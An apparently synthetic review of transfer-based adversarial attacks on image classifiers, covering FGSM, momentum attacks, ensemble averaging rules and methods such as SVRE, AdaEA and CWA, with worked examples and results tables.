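# Ensemble and intermediate-layer adversarial attacks as baselines for transfer between neural network architectures

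## Why attacks on one network fool another, and how this is measured

An adversarial image is one that has been altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify it, while a person sees little or no difference. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and found that some of their altered images also fooled networks other than the one used to make them. On handwritten digits, images made on one small network fooled a narrower one 20.3% of the time, whereas random noise of larger average size caused no errors in it. Images made on the narrower network fooled the first only 6.6% of the time.

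An adversarial image is transferable if it was computed to fool one network but also fools another. This lets an attacker compute the image on a source model, whose weights they can inspect, and use it against a victim model, whose weights and architecture they do not know. In most experiments, both models have learned from the same training data, which gives the attacker an advantage. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) follows this convention in its benchmark of more than 30 attacks.

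Two kinds of attack serve as standard baselines for transfer, the yardsticks a new method has to beat. An ensemble attack optimises one image against several source models at once. An intermediate-layer attack disturbs the features inside a source model instead of its final output. A rival approach puts the effort into the source model itself, training or retraining it for the attack; such a network is a substitute model. (Many papers use "surrogate" or "substitute" for any source model, off the shelf or not.)

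### From pixels to a class

An image classifier takes an array of pixel values and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. Most transfer research uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, so each image yields 1,000 logits.

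A network's hidden layers lie between the pixels and the logits. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each position. The next layer runs its own filters over those maps, so values deeper in the network depend on larger regions of the image. ResNet-50, VGG-16 and Inception-v3, the usual source models, are all CNNs.

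A vision transformer (ViT) first cuts the image into square patches, typically 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. Each layer updates every token with a weighted mix of all the tokens. The weights come from attention, which calculates how relevant each token is to every other token. A ViT can therefore relate opposite corners of the image in its first layer, while a CNN needs many layers to combine information from regions that far apart. An attack on hidden features targets the feature maps in a CNN and the tokens in a ViT.

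### The attacker's problem and three ways to solve it

Write $x$ for the clean image, $y$ for its true class and $f$ for the source model. The loss $L(f(x), y)$ is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that $f$ assigns to $y$, and it grows as the network becomes less sure of the right answer. The attacker looks for an image $x'$ that makes the loss as large as possible without straying far from $x$:

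$$\max_{x'} \; L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The symbol $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Common budgets are 8/255 and 16/255, which means 8 or 16 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The attacker solves the problem for the source network alone and hopes the result also fools the victim.

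This is the untargeted version, which accepts any wrong class. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class $t$, so it minimizes $L(f(x'), t)$ instead. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried the momentum attack described below with a target class, and its success rate on other networks never reached 3%.

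The oldest of the three standard solutions takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y))$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. If the loss were exactly linear around $x$, moving every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ in its loss-raising direction would raise the loss as much as the budget allows.

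A network's loss is not linear over that distance, and the gradient at $x$ may point the wrong way by the time the image has moved. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\}, \quad x_0 = x$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, and $\alpha$ is the step size, often $\epsilon$ divided by the number of steps. If a pixel value is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, clipping moves it back to that limit.

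Momentum I-FGSM (MI-FGSM) comes from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It replaces the current gradient with a running total $g$, which starts at zero:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})\}$$

The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step. The method reduces to I-FGSM at $\mu = 0$ and adds up all past gradients without decay at $\mu = 1$, the value that transferred best in the paper's tests. Dividing each gradient by its $\|\cdot\|_1$ norm, the sum of its absolute values, keeps an unusually large one from dominating the accumulated gradient.

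### Why some perturbations carry over and others do not

Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer using a linear model. If the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by $\epsilon m n$. The change in the output therefore grows with the number of inputs, even when the change to each one is tiny, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. On this view, a perturbation transfers if it is large enough and points roughly along the victim network's gradient. That rough alignment is likely if networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights.

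They tested the idea with digit images that had fooled a deep network. When a shallow linear classifier also got such an image wrong, it picked the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. For a highly non-linear classifier, the figure was 54.3%. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which contradicts the explanation's premise that a network is nearly linear around the image. The looser claim that separately trained networks share some harmful directions does not depend on that premise.

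If attacks transfer through directions that networks share, an attack can also fail to transfer by finding directions that are not shared. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for images from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026). The images were made on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255, and the two iterative attacks used ten steps.

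| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |

I-FGSM fools the network it was computed on almost every time, another CNN about a third of the time, and the ViT hardly ever. FGSM, which takes a single crude step, fools the source network less often and the other two more often, because I-FGSM overfits to the source model.

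Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had already noticed in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that one-step attacks transferred better than iterative ones. They suggested, without testing it, that iterative methods overfit to one network's parameters. Dong and colleagues offered a geometric explanation. Networks trained on the same task draw similar boundaries between classes, but each also has its own small regions near an image where it misclassifies. I-FGSM greedily follows the gradient at each step and tends to end in a region that other networks lack. In their experiments on Inception-v3, its success on other networks fell gradually as the number of steps rose from one to ten, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. Successive updates also pointed in more similar directions with momentum, as one would expect if momentum carries the image past these regions. But they acknowledge that steadier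 updates also produce a larger overall perturbation within the same per-pixel limit, which alone may improve transfer.

The MI-FGSM row shows that an attack can be strong on the source network and also transfer. But attacks with momentum can still overfit to the source. Zhao and colleagues ran the momentum attacks for longer and found that they converged within ten steps, and that further steps could reduce transfer. Other kinds of attack often had not converged by then, so the usual ten-step limit can stop them too early.

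### Image transformations

An attacker can reduce overfitting with little extra computation by altering the image at random before computing each gradient. The attacker might resize the current image and pad the edges back to full size, or shift it a few pixels sideways. The attacker then computes the gradient of $L(f(T(x_t)), y)$, where $T$ is the random transformation, and applies the update to the untransformed image. This discourages perturbations that work only at exact pixel positions. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adding random resizing and padding to MI-FGSM on the same ResNet-50 raised success from 57.9% to 71.0% on VGG-16 and from 14.5% to 27.5% on the ViT. Transformations combine with almost any attack, so papers treat them and the update rule as the optimisation back-end on which an attack's own idea is built.

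### Two measures that run in opposite directions

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial images that the victim misclassifies. For $N$ images it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(f_v(x'_i) \ne y_i\big)$$

where $f_v$ is the victim and $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. For a targeted attack, only images that land in the chosen class count. Higher means a stronger attack.

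Victim accuracy is the share of adversarial images that the victim still classifies correctly, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. For untargeted attacks on the same images, accuracy and success rate add up to 100%. Li and colleagues report accuracy because a fair success rate normally requires clean images that every victim classifies correctly, so adding a victim later would mean choosing the images again. In their benchmark, I-FGSM on a ResNet-50 leaves the victims with an average accuracy of 87.79% at a budget of 8/255. Switching to a back-end with a momentum-type update and four random transformations lowers the average to 35.70%, which means the success rate rises from about 12% to about 64%.

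Measured transfer rates also depend on which images are counted. Kurakin and colleagues attacked one Inception-v3 with images made on another that differed only in its random starting point and the order of its training examples. Among images that had fooled the source, the one-step attack transferred 56% of the time and the iterative attack 46%. When every image was counted, the victim's error rates were almost equal, at 52% and 51%, but these include the roughly one-fifth of images that the victim would have misclassified without any attack. The one-step advantage does not come only from filtering by the source, however. Dong and colleagues used only images that all their networks classified correctly when clean, counted every attacked image, and found that the one-step attack (FGSM) transferred better than the iterative one (I-FGSM) in most pairings of source and victim.

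We can infer little about the victim from a low success rate alone. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, a 2026 study of networks that spot faked images, found that transfer depended strongly on the pairing of source and victim, and that whether shared architecture or shared training data mattered more varied with the attack. The study cautions against treating failed transfer as evidence of robustness. For example, with the same ResNet-50 as the source, I-FGSM fools the ViT in the table 7.5% of the time, while the strongest transformation-based attack that Wang and colleagues tested fools it 90.6% of the time.

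### Three remedies, and what a baseline is for

Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial image to training a model, with the source models as the training data and transfer to an unseen victim as generalisation. An ensemble attack should therefore help, because using several source models is like training on more data. An image that exploits a flaw in only one source model is less likely to fool the others.

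Zhao and colleagues give the usual rationale for intermediate-layer attacks, which is that a network's final output is often specific to that network, while its middle layers hold more generic features. The attacker still changes only pixels, using a hidden layer to define the objective. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) shows why adding noise directly to the hidden values is different, using two networks that compute exactly the same function through different internal representations. Any change to the input affects both outputs identically, but a change to one network's hidden values will typically fail in the other.

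Methods that build a better substitute keep the same objective but change the network that supplies the gradients, often to make it respond more smoothly to small input changes.

Testing whether such an idea works requires a baseline that differs from the new attack only in that idea. Papers have often omitted this baseline. Variance tuning, a method from 2021, averages gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Zhao and colleagues measured its success rate from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 as 68.62% with 20 copies, against 65.38% for the older resizing-and-padding attack with a single copy. The older attack reached 76.46% when it also used 20 copies. Li and colleagues compared variance tuning and two other methods each with a plain attack that used the same kind of random changes and the same number of gradient computations. The plain attack was stronger in all three cases.

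## Averaging several source models

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, optimised one image against several source models, whereas momentum and random transformations improve attacks that use a single source model. They had found that targeted attacks on one large ImageNet classifier almost never made a second classifier predict the chosen class. With the ensemble, a sizeable share of targeted images transferred for the first time.

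### The 2016 experiment

The five networks were ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, all CNNs pretrained on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues picked 100 images that all five classified correctly. For each image, they chose by hand a target class far in meaning from the true one, such as "window screen" for a viaduct. They then held out each network in turn as the victim and ran the attack on the other four.

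The targeted attack minimises

$$-\log\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_{k,t}(x')\Big) + \lambda\, d(x, x')$$

where $p_{k,t}$ is the probability that source model $k$ gives to the target class $t$, and $d$ measures the distance from the clean image. The weights $w_k$ add up to one, and here they were equal. In practice the researchers set $\lambda$ to zero, so only the step size and the number of steps limited how far the image moved. They measured the perturbation afterwards as a root mean square deviation (RMSD), the square root of the average squared change in pixel value. Their perturbations had an RMSD of 17 to 31 on the 0–255 scale. No image within the now common budget of 16/255 can exceed 16, so their success rates are not comparable with recent ones.

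The table compares the four-model ensemble with the best single source for each victim. The untargeted columns give the victim's accuracy in per cent (lower means a stronger attack), and the targeted columns give the percentage of images that the victim classified as the target class (higher means a stronger attack).

| Victim | Untargeted, best single source | Untargeted, four sources | Targeted, best single source | Targeted, four sources |
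|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 19 | 0 | 5 | 38 |
| ResNet-101 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 43 |
| ResNet-50 | 17 | 2 | 2 | 46 |
| VGG-16 | 19 | 6 | 2 | 24 |
| GoogLeNet | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 |

The untargeted ensemble images were also less distorted, with an RMSD of about 17 against 23 for the single-source images. On GoogLeNet, the ensemble only matched VGG-16 alone, though with a smaller perturbation. The targeted images had an RMSD of about 30 with either method, so extra distortion does not explain the ensemble's gain. The ensemble used four gradients per step, but the loss on a single source had already levelled off by the end of its 100 steps, so extra computation probably does not explain the gain either.

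With 100 images, each percentage point is one image, so gaps of two or three points mean little. The more serious limit is that three of the five networks are ResNets. When one ResNet was the victim, the other two were among the sources. The two non-ResNet victims, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, had the lowest targeted transfer rates.

### Why the target class got lost

Liu and colleagues looked for the reason in the shape of the regions that each network assigns to each class. They mapped every network's predictions across a plane through one image, spanned by VGG-16's gradient and a random perpendicular direction. The border of the correct class was in about the same place for all five networks, and an untargeted attack only has to cross that border. A targeted attack has to land in the region of one particular wrong class, and the layout of those regions further out differed between networks.

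No network's map contained more than 21 of the 1,000 classes. A one-step attack moves along a single line, which will usually miss the target class's region. One-step targeted attacks hit the target only about 1% of the time even on their own source models, and adding more source models did not help. Iterative attacks can change direction between steps. Those using a single source model reached the target on that model at least 97% of the time, but the points they reached were not in the target region of any other network.

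An ensemble attack has to find a point where the target regions of several models overlap. The researchers drew a second map along the direction of a targeted ensemble perturbation made without ResNet-101. The target regions of the four source models had almost the same centre, and ResNet-101 had a smaller region of the same class there. The map covers one image, so it illustrates the explanation but does not test it. *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks* (2020) gives a similar explanation, in which an ensemble image is less likely to get stuck in an optimum specific to one model.

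*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a team in a 2017 contest that met the same failure with single source models. Its ten-step targeted attacks on 1,000 images had hit rates close to zero on other networks. Ensembles did not make targeted transfer reliable either. Dong and colleagues used six source models and a budget of 48/255, three times the usual one, and their momentum attack hit the target on 11.4% to 17.6% of images when the victim was an ordinary CNN. The rate stayed below 1% against victims that had undergone adversarial training, which adds adversarial images to the training data. Part of the later progress came from changing the loss. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) attacked three source models at a time, with a victim of a different architecture, and found that ordinary cross-entropy did poorly and that recalibrating the logits helped considerably.

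### Probabilities, logits or losses

The formula above averages the probabilities of the source models. Dong and colleagues compared this with averaging one stage earlier, at the logits, or one stage later, at the losses. For an untargeted attack on an image of true class $y$, the three versions are:

$$L_{\text{prob}} = -\log \sum_k w_k\, p_{k,y}$$

$$L_{\text{logit}} = -\log\, \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_k w_k\, l_k\Big)_y$$

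$$L_{\text{loss}} = -\sum_k w_k \log p_{k,y}$$

Here $l_k$ is the list of logits from model $k$. Averaging logits amounts to taking the geometric mean of the models' probabilities for each class and rescaling the results to add up to one. (The literature is not consistent about credit. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, attribute loss averaging to Liu and colleagues, whose stated objective averages probabilities.)

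Dong and colleagues used four CNNs, held out one at a time as the victim, and gave the other three equal weights. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of untargeted MI-FGSM with ten steps and a budget of 16/255, next to those of the best single source model from the same paper.

| Victim | Best single source | Losses | Probabilities | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 69.8 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 87.9 |
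| Inception-v4 | 62.1 | 72.5 | 77.4 | 81.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 54.9 | 70.8 | 73.9 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 50.6 | 65.2 | 67.0 | 69.6 |

Logit averaging ranked first in all twelve comparisons, which cover the attack here as well as FGSM and I-FGSM. The choice of averaging rule matters less than using an ensemble. The weakest rule beats the best single source by 10 to 16 points, and averaging logits instead of losses adds another 4 to 9.

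Dong and colleagues say, rather vaguely, that logits preserve finer detail about each model's output. A small calculation gives a more concrete reason.

### A worked example with two classes

Suppose there are two classes and two source models. Let $m_k$ be the logit margin of model $k$, its logit for the true class minus its logit for the other class. The model's probability for the true class is then $p_k = 1/(1+e^{-m_k})$, and an untargeted attack has to push both margins down. Under each rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image has the form

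$$\nabla_x L = -\left(c_1 \nabla_x m_1 + c_2 \nabla_x m_2\right)$$

and the rules differ only in the weights $c_k$:

- averaging losses gives $c_k = (1-p_k)/2$;
- averaging probabilities gives $c_k = p_k(1-p_k)/(p_1+p_2)$;
- averaging logits gives $c_k = (1-\bar p)/2$, where $\bar p$ is the probability that belongs to the average margin.

Suppose $p_1 = 0.99$ for the first model and $p_2 = 0.5$ for the second. Their margins are 4.6 and 0, so the average margin is 2.3 and $\bar p$ is about 0.91.

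| Rule | Weight on the confident model | Weight on the undecided model |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| Probabilities | 0.007 | 0.17 |
| Logits | 0.046 | 0.046 |

Loss averaging weights the undecided model 50 times as heavily as the confident one, and probability averaging about 25 times. Both come close to attacking the undecided model alone. Logit averaging weights the two models equally. The same is true with 1,000 classes, because when the ensemble weights are equal, the derivative of the loss with respect to a model's logits is the same for every model.

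Only the ratio of the weights matters for these attacks, because the sign function discards the size of the gradient and MI-FGSM also normalises it. In *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024) found the same ranking as Dong and colleagues (logits, then probabilities, then losses), but they attributed the advantage of logit averaging to a stronger gradient. In the example, the weights under logit averaging add up to less than those under either alternative, so their even split looks like the better explanation.

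An uneven split matters because the models' gradients mostly point in different directions, so a step against one model does little against another. Liu and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradients of each pair of their networks, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and found averages of 0.01 to 0.04. The cosine between two random directions in an image of 150,528 values would typically differ from zero by only about 0.003, so the gradients are somewhat aligned, but far less than the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues suggests. The attack therefore makes little progress against a model with almost no weight in the average. Gradients can also point in opposing directions, and equal weights do not solve that problem.

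The imbalance changes as the attack proceeds. Suppose the attack has driven the second model's probability down to 0.01 while the first model's is still 0.99. Loss averaging then puts 99 times as much weight on the second model, which is already fooled. Probability averaging weights the two equally, and if $p_2$ falls further, it gives more weight to the first. This may be why averaging probabilities outperformed averaging losses in eleven of Dong and colleagues' twelve comparisons, by at most 0.6 points with one-step FGSM and by up to 4.9 with MI-FGSM.

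For a targeted attack, the order of these two rules should reverse. The same formulas apply, but $p_k$ is now the probability of the target class, which the attack tries to raise. If two models give the target probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, loss averaging weights them by 0.25 and about 0.5, which favours the model further from the target. Probability averaging weights them by about 0.49 and 0.02, so it mostly keeps improving the model that already gives the target a probability of 0.5. The contest team mentioned above found that loss averaging beat probability averaging for targeted attacks at a given number of steps, but they gave a different explanation, which is that averaging probabilities couples the models inside one logarithm and makes the loss harder to optimise.

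Liu and colleagues noticed a related weakness in their own results. Their targeted images produced the target label in only 63% to 99% of attempts on the source models themselves, and they pointed out that the objective does not require the images to fool any individual model. Their procedure probably reduced the imbalance, though, because they computed a separate update for each of the four source models using Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update by the recent size of the gradient, and then added the updates together.

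Even when the margins are weighted equally, a model whose logits change more steeply with the image has a larger margin gradient, so it dominates the average and has more influence on the pixels. Logit averaging is still a common default, and *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) adopts it for its simplicity and effectiveness.

### Source models as training data

The usual argument for ensembles is the comparison that Dong and colleagues drew between making an adversarial image and training a model. Chen and colleagues write it as an equation. The attacker would like to raise the expected loss over the set $\mathcal{F}$ of all classifiers that might turn out to be the victim, but can only compute an average over the $K$ source models at hand:

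$$\mathbb{E}_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\,[L(f(x'), y)] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(f_k(x'), y)$$

The attack adjusts the pixels as training adjusts weights, and each source model serves as a training example. This comparison fits the results above and the finding in *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) that attack success keeps rising as the ensemble grows.

However, the right-hand side of the equation is loss averaging, which came last in Dong and colleagues' untargeted tests. Logit averaging takes the loss of an averaged model, which is not the same as the average loss over a sample of models. The argument is a good reason to use several source models, but it does not explain why logit averaging works best.

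The weak premise in the argument for averaging is that the source models are a fair sample of the possible victims. A model's error on its training data is evidence of its error on new data because the standard theory treats both as independent draws from one distribution. In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) accept that source models are not independent, since they usually learn similar tasks from similar data, and prove a bound that allows for the dependence. Their main theorem still places the sources and the victim in the same parameter space, though they discuss an extension to different spaces. Three or four source models would also be a very small training set in other settings, and Chen and colleagues add that the number of source models is normally too small for this kind of theory to guarantee much.

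Researchers use the trained networks that are available as source models, not a random sample, and those networks come in architecture families. When Liu and colleagues held out VGG-16, three of the four remaining sources were ResNets, so weighting the models equally gave ResNets three quarters of the total weight. A leave-one-out test cannot reveal this problem, because the victim comes from the same small pool as the sources. It estimates how well the attack transfers to another network of the kind the researchers collected, which in both of these studies was a CNN trained on ImageNet.

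There is a little evidence on victims from outside the pool. Liu and colleagues also tried their images on a commercial image-labelling service with unknown training data and its own set of labels. They judged that 18% of the targeted ensemble images received labels close to the target class, whereas the same images had hit the target exactly on 38% of attempts against the held-out ResNet-152. Dong and colleagues tested adversarially trained victims, which also differ from the ordinary pool. Their untargeted ensemble attack fooled these victims 23.3% to 40.3% of the time using six source models, two of them adversarially trained. With three source models, it fooled ordinary CNNs 69.6% to 87.9% of the time. Some of that gap must come from the adversarially trained victims being harder to fool from any source, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of their being unlike the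 sources.

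## Combining source models that disagree

Suppose an attack can change two pixel values. The gradient of the loss for these values is (4, 1) in model A and (−2, 1) in model B. The average is (1, 1), so an attack that uses the average raises both values by one step. To a first approximation, this changes A's loss by 4 + 1 = 5 times the step size and B's by −2 + 1 = −1 times. The step works well against A, but it makes B slightly more confident of the right answer. Raising only the second value would have increased both losses by about the step size.

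When two source models' gradients have opposite signs at the same pixel value, their contributions to the average partly or wholly cancel. This gradient conflict is common even between gradients that are not opposed overall. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports very low cosines between the signs of several networks' gradients for one image. The cosine between two lists of signs is the share of entries that match minus the share that differ, so a cosine near zero means that two networks' gradients have different signs at nearly half of all pixel values. Adding more source models can make the cancellation worse.

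Four attacks are designed to improve on the plain average. SVRE and AdaEA reduce the disagreement between source models, the common weakness attack (CWA) searches for images where the models disagree little, and SMER is designed to preserve the disagreement.

### SVRE: correcting one model's gradient at a time

SVRE, the attack of Xiong and colleagues, borrows a technique from training. A gradient computed from one random training example differs from the average over all the data, and variance reduction subtracts an estimate of that difference. SVRE treats the source models as the data. Each step of the attack runs as follows:

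1. Compute the ensemble's average gradient $g^{ens}$ at the current image $x_t$, and make a working copy $\tilde x_0 = x_t$.
2. Pick one source model $k$ at random and compute a corrected gradient at the working copy:

$$\tilde g_m = \nabla L_k(\tilde x_m) - \big(\nabla L_k(x_t) - g^{ens}\big)$$

3. Add $\tilde g_m$ to an inner momentum total and move the working copy by one sign step. Repeat from step 2 until $M$ inner steps are done.
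4. Discard the working copy, add the inner total to the outer momentum, and take one sign step from $x_t$.

The bracket is the amount by which model $k$'s gradient differed from the average at $x_t$. The corrected gradient is therefore the ensemble average plus the change in model $k$'s gradient since $x_t$. In the example, the first inner step gives (1, 1) whichever model the attack picks. If B's gradient has changed from (−2, 1) to (−4, 1) by the time the attack picks B, the corrected gradient is (−1, 1). If the gradients never changed, SVRE would take the same direction as plain averaging. Any advantage must therefore come from sampling how the gradients change near the current image, since SVRE does not remove the conflict at the image itself.

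Xiong and colleagues used four CNNs, three from the Inception family and one ResNet, and held out each in turn as the victim. With a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, replacing logit averaging with SVRE raised average success from 62.8% to 79.0% with I-FGSM and from 84.1% to 93.6% with MI-FGSM. With a back-end that added three image transformations, success rose only from 97.1% to 98.4%, where there was little room to improve. When all four CNNs served as sources against three adversarially trained CNNs, SVRE raised MI-FGSM's success from 44.0% to 54.2%.

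These gains require a lot of computation. With four source models and 16 inner steps, SVRE needs 36 gradients per step, while averaging needs 4. Xiong and colleagues tested whether computation alone could explain the gain by running plain averaging for more steps, up to 360 gradients in total, and its success gradually fell. But MI-FGSM converges within about ten steps, so a stricter control would use the extra gradients on randomly altered copies of the image.

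### AdaEA: adaptive weights and a filter

*An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdaEA, which weights the average toward source models whose gradients transfer well to the other sources. It also discards the gradient at pixels where the sources disagree strongly.

To set the weights, the attack takes a trial step along each model's gradient and measures the effect on every source model. Let $s_{k,i}$ be the loss of model $k$ after a trial step along model $i$'s gradient. With $K$ source models, model $i$ gets the score

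$$\rho_i = \frac{\beta}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq i} \frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}}$$

Each ratio compares the damage that model $i$'s step does to model $k$ with the damage that model $k$'s own step does. A softmax turns the scores into weights, which the attack uses to average the models' outputs. The constant $\beta$, set to 10, controls how strongly the weights respond to differences between the ratios. For two models with ratios of 0.9 and 0.8, multiplying by $\beta$ gives scores of 9 and 8, and the softmax gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

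This procedure measures transfer only among the source models. If three of four sources come from one architecture family, their gradients will probably transfer well to one another. The fourth model may then get a low weight even if it is the only one that resembles the victim.

The filter works on each pixel separately. Each model's gradient at a pixel has three entries, one per colour channel, and AdaEA computes the cosine between these gradients for every pair of models. Where the average cosine is −0.3 or lower, it sets the ensemble gradient to zero. If each value in the example is a one-channel pixel, the cosine is −1 for the first pixel and 1 for the second. The filter turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), which raises both losses, but their total rises by 2 instead of 4.

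The experiments used two CNNs and two small ViTs as source models to attack four CNNs and four ViTs, using I-FGSM with a budget of 8/255. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10, where average attack success rose from 26.6% with plain averaging to 45.1%. On ImageNet it rose from 46.4% to 49.4%, with average gains of about 5 points against the ViTs and about 1 point against the CNNs.

Chen, Yin and colleagues tested the two parts of AdaEA separately on CIFAR-10. The weights alone raised success from 27.3% to 39.8%, the filter alone raised it to 42.4%, and both together raised it to 44.8%, so their gains overlap a good deal. When all three sources were CNNs, AdaEA's advantage on CIFAR-10 shrank to about 6 points on CNN victims and 3 on ViTs. Much of its benefit seems to depend on mixing architectures, whose gradients differ most.

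### CWA: flat regions near every model's optimum

Chen, Zhang and colleagues, whose account of source models as training data came up earlier, object that lower gradient variance does not always mean better generalisation. They start instead from a second-order approximation of the loss. Let $J_i = -L_i$, so that the attacker wants $J_i$ to be low, and let $p_i$ be the local minimum of $J_i$ closest to the image $x$. Then

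$$J_i(x) \approx J_i(p_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x - p_i)^\top H_i\,(x - p_i)$$

The linear term is zero because the gradient is zero at a minimum. The Hessian $H_i$, the matrix of second derivatives at $p_i$, measures how sharply the objective curves there. The goal is a low average of $J_i$ over all possible victims.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues leave the $J_i(p_i)$ term alone, on the ground that local optima in neural networks are nearly as good as global ones. The results they cite concern the weights of a network during training, though, and an attack changes pixels. For the remaining term they derive an upper bound, assuming that curvature and distance are uncorrelated:

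$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\|H_i\|_F\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-p_i\|_2^2\big]$$

Here $\|H_i\|_F$ is the overall size of the Hessian's entries. In one dimension, with a curvature of 2 and a distance of 3, the quadratic term is ½ × 2 × 9 = 9. Halving the curvature reduces it to 4.5, and halving the distance reduces it to 2.25. A "common weakness" is a point where the objective is flat and every model's optimum is close.

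CWA has one component for each property. It uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) for flatness. SAM moves the image slightly in the direction that weakens the attack, then computes the next gradient from there. An image at a narrow optimum loses most of its effect after a small move, so repeating this step favours broad optima.

The component for closeness, the cosine similarity encourager (CSE), addresses gradient conflict. Suppose A's gradient is (4, 1) and B's is (−4, −1). Their average is zero, so an attack on the average stops, although a different step could still raise either model's loss. The image is at an optimum of the ensemble but not of either model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues show that, at such a point, an upper bound on the distance to the models' optima shrinks as the dot products between the models' gradients increase. The bound also contains a constant that grows as the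 Hessians get smaller, so flattening the objective loosens the bound. The argument is a reason to try both components together, but it does not guarantee that they help each other.

Optimising the dot products directly would require second derivatives. CSE avoids this by updating the image with one source model after another. If model A's update comes first, model B's gradient is computed on the image that A's update has changed. Averaged over the possible orders, the resulting changes in the gradients push the image towards points where the gradients are better aligned.

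The full attack combines the components in each step:

1. Compute the ensemble gradient and take the short step that weakens the attack.
2. Go through the source models one at a time. For each, scale the gradient to length 1, add it to an inner momentum total, and move the image by $\beta$ times that total.
3. Add the overall displacement to the outer momentum and take one sign step from the image that began the round.

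The proof that this aligns the gradients assumes a very small $\beta$, but the experiments use $\beta = 50$. A gradient of length 1 spread over 150,528 values has a typical entry of about 0.0026, so before clipping, one inner update would move a typical pixel value by about 0.13 of its full range, twice the budget of 16/255. The measured effect on alignment is small. Compared with plain averaging, the method raised the average cosine similarity between source models' gradients from 0.185 to 0.193, and between source and victim gradients from 0.024 to 0.032.

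The main experiment used six source models: four ordinary ResNets, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained transformer. The 31 victim models included 16 ordinary networks and 8 adversarially trained ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that CWA beat logit averaging by 30 points against leading defence models. On an ordinary ViT, CSE alone gained nearly 30 points. They attribute this gain to CSE's ability to use the source transformer, which the ResNets outweigh in a plain average.

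Their appendix shows how much success rates depend on those source models. The table gives the average rates, in per cent, when the four ordinary ResNets are the only sources.

| Attack | Three ordinary transformers | Eight adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 58.3 | 34.8 |
| SAM alone | 67.7 | – |
| CWA | 53.1 | 36.7 |

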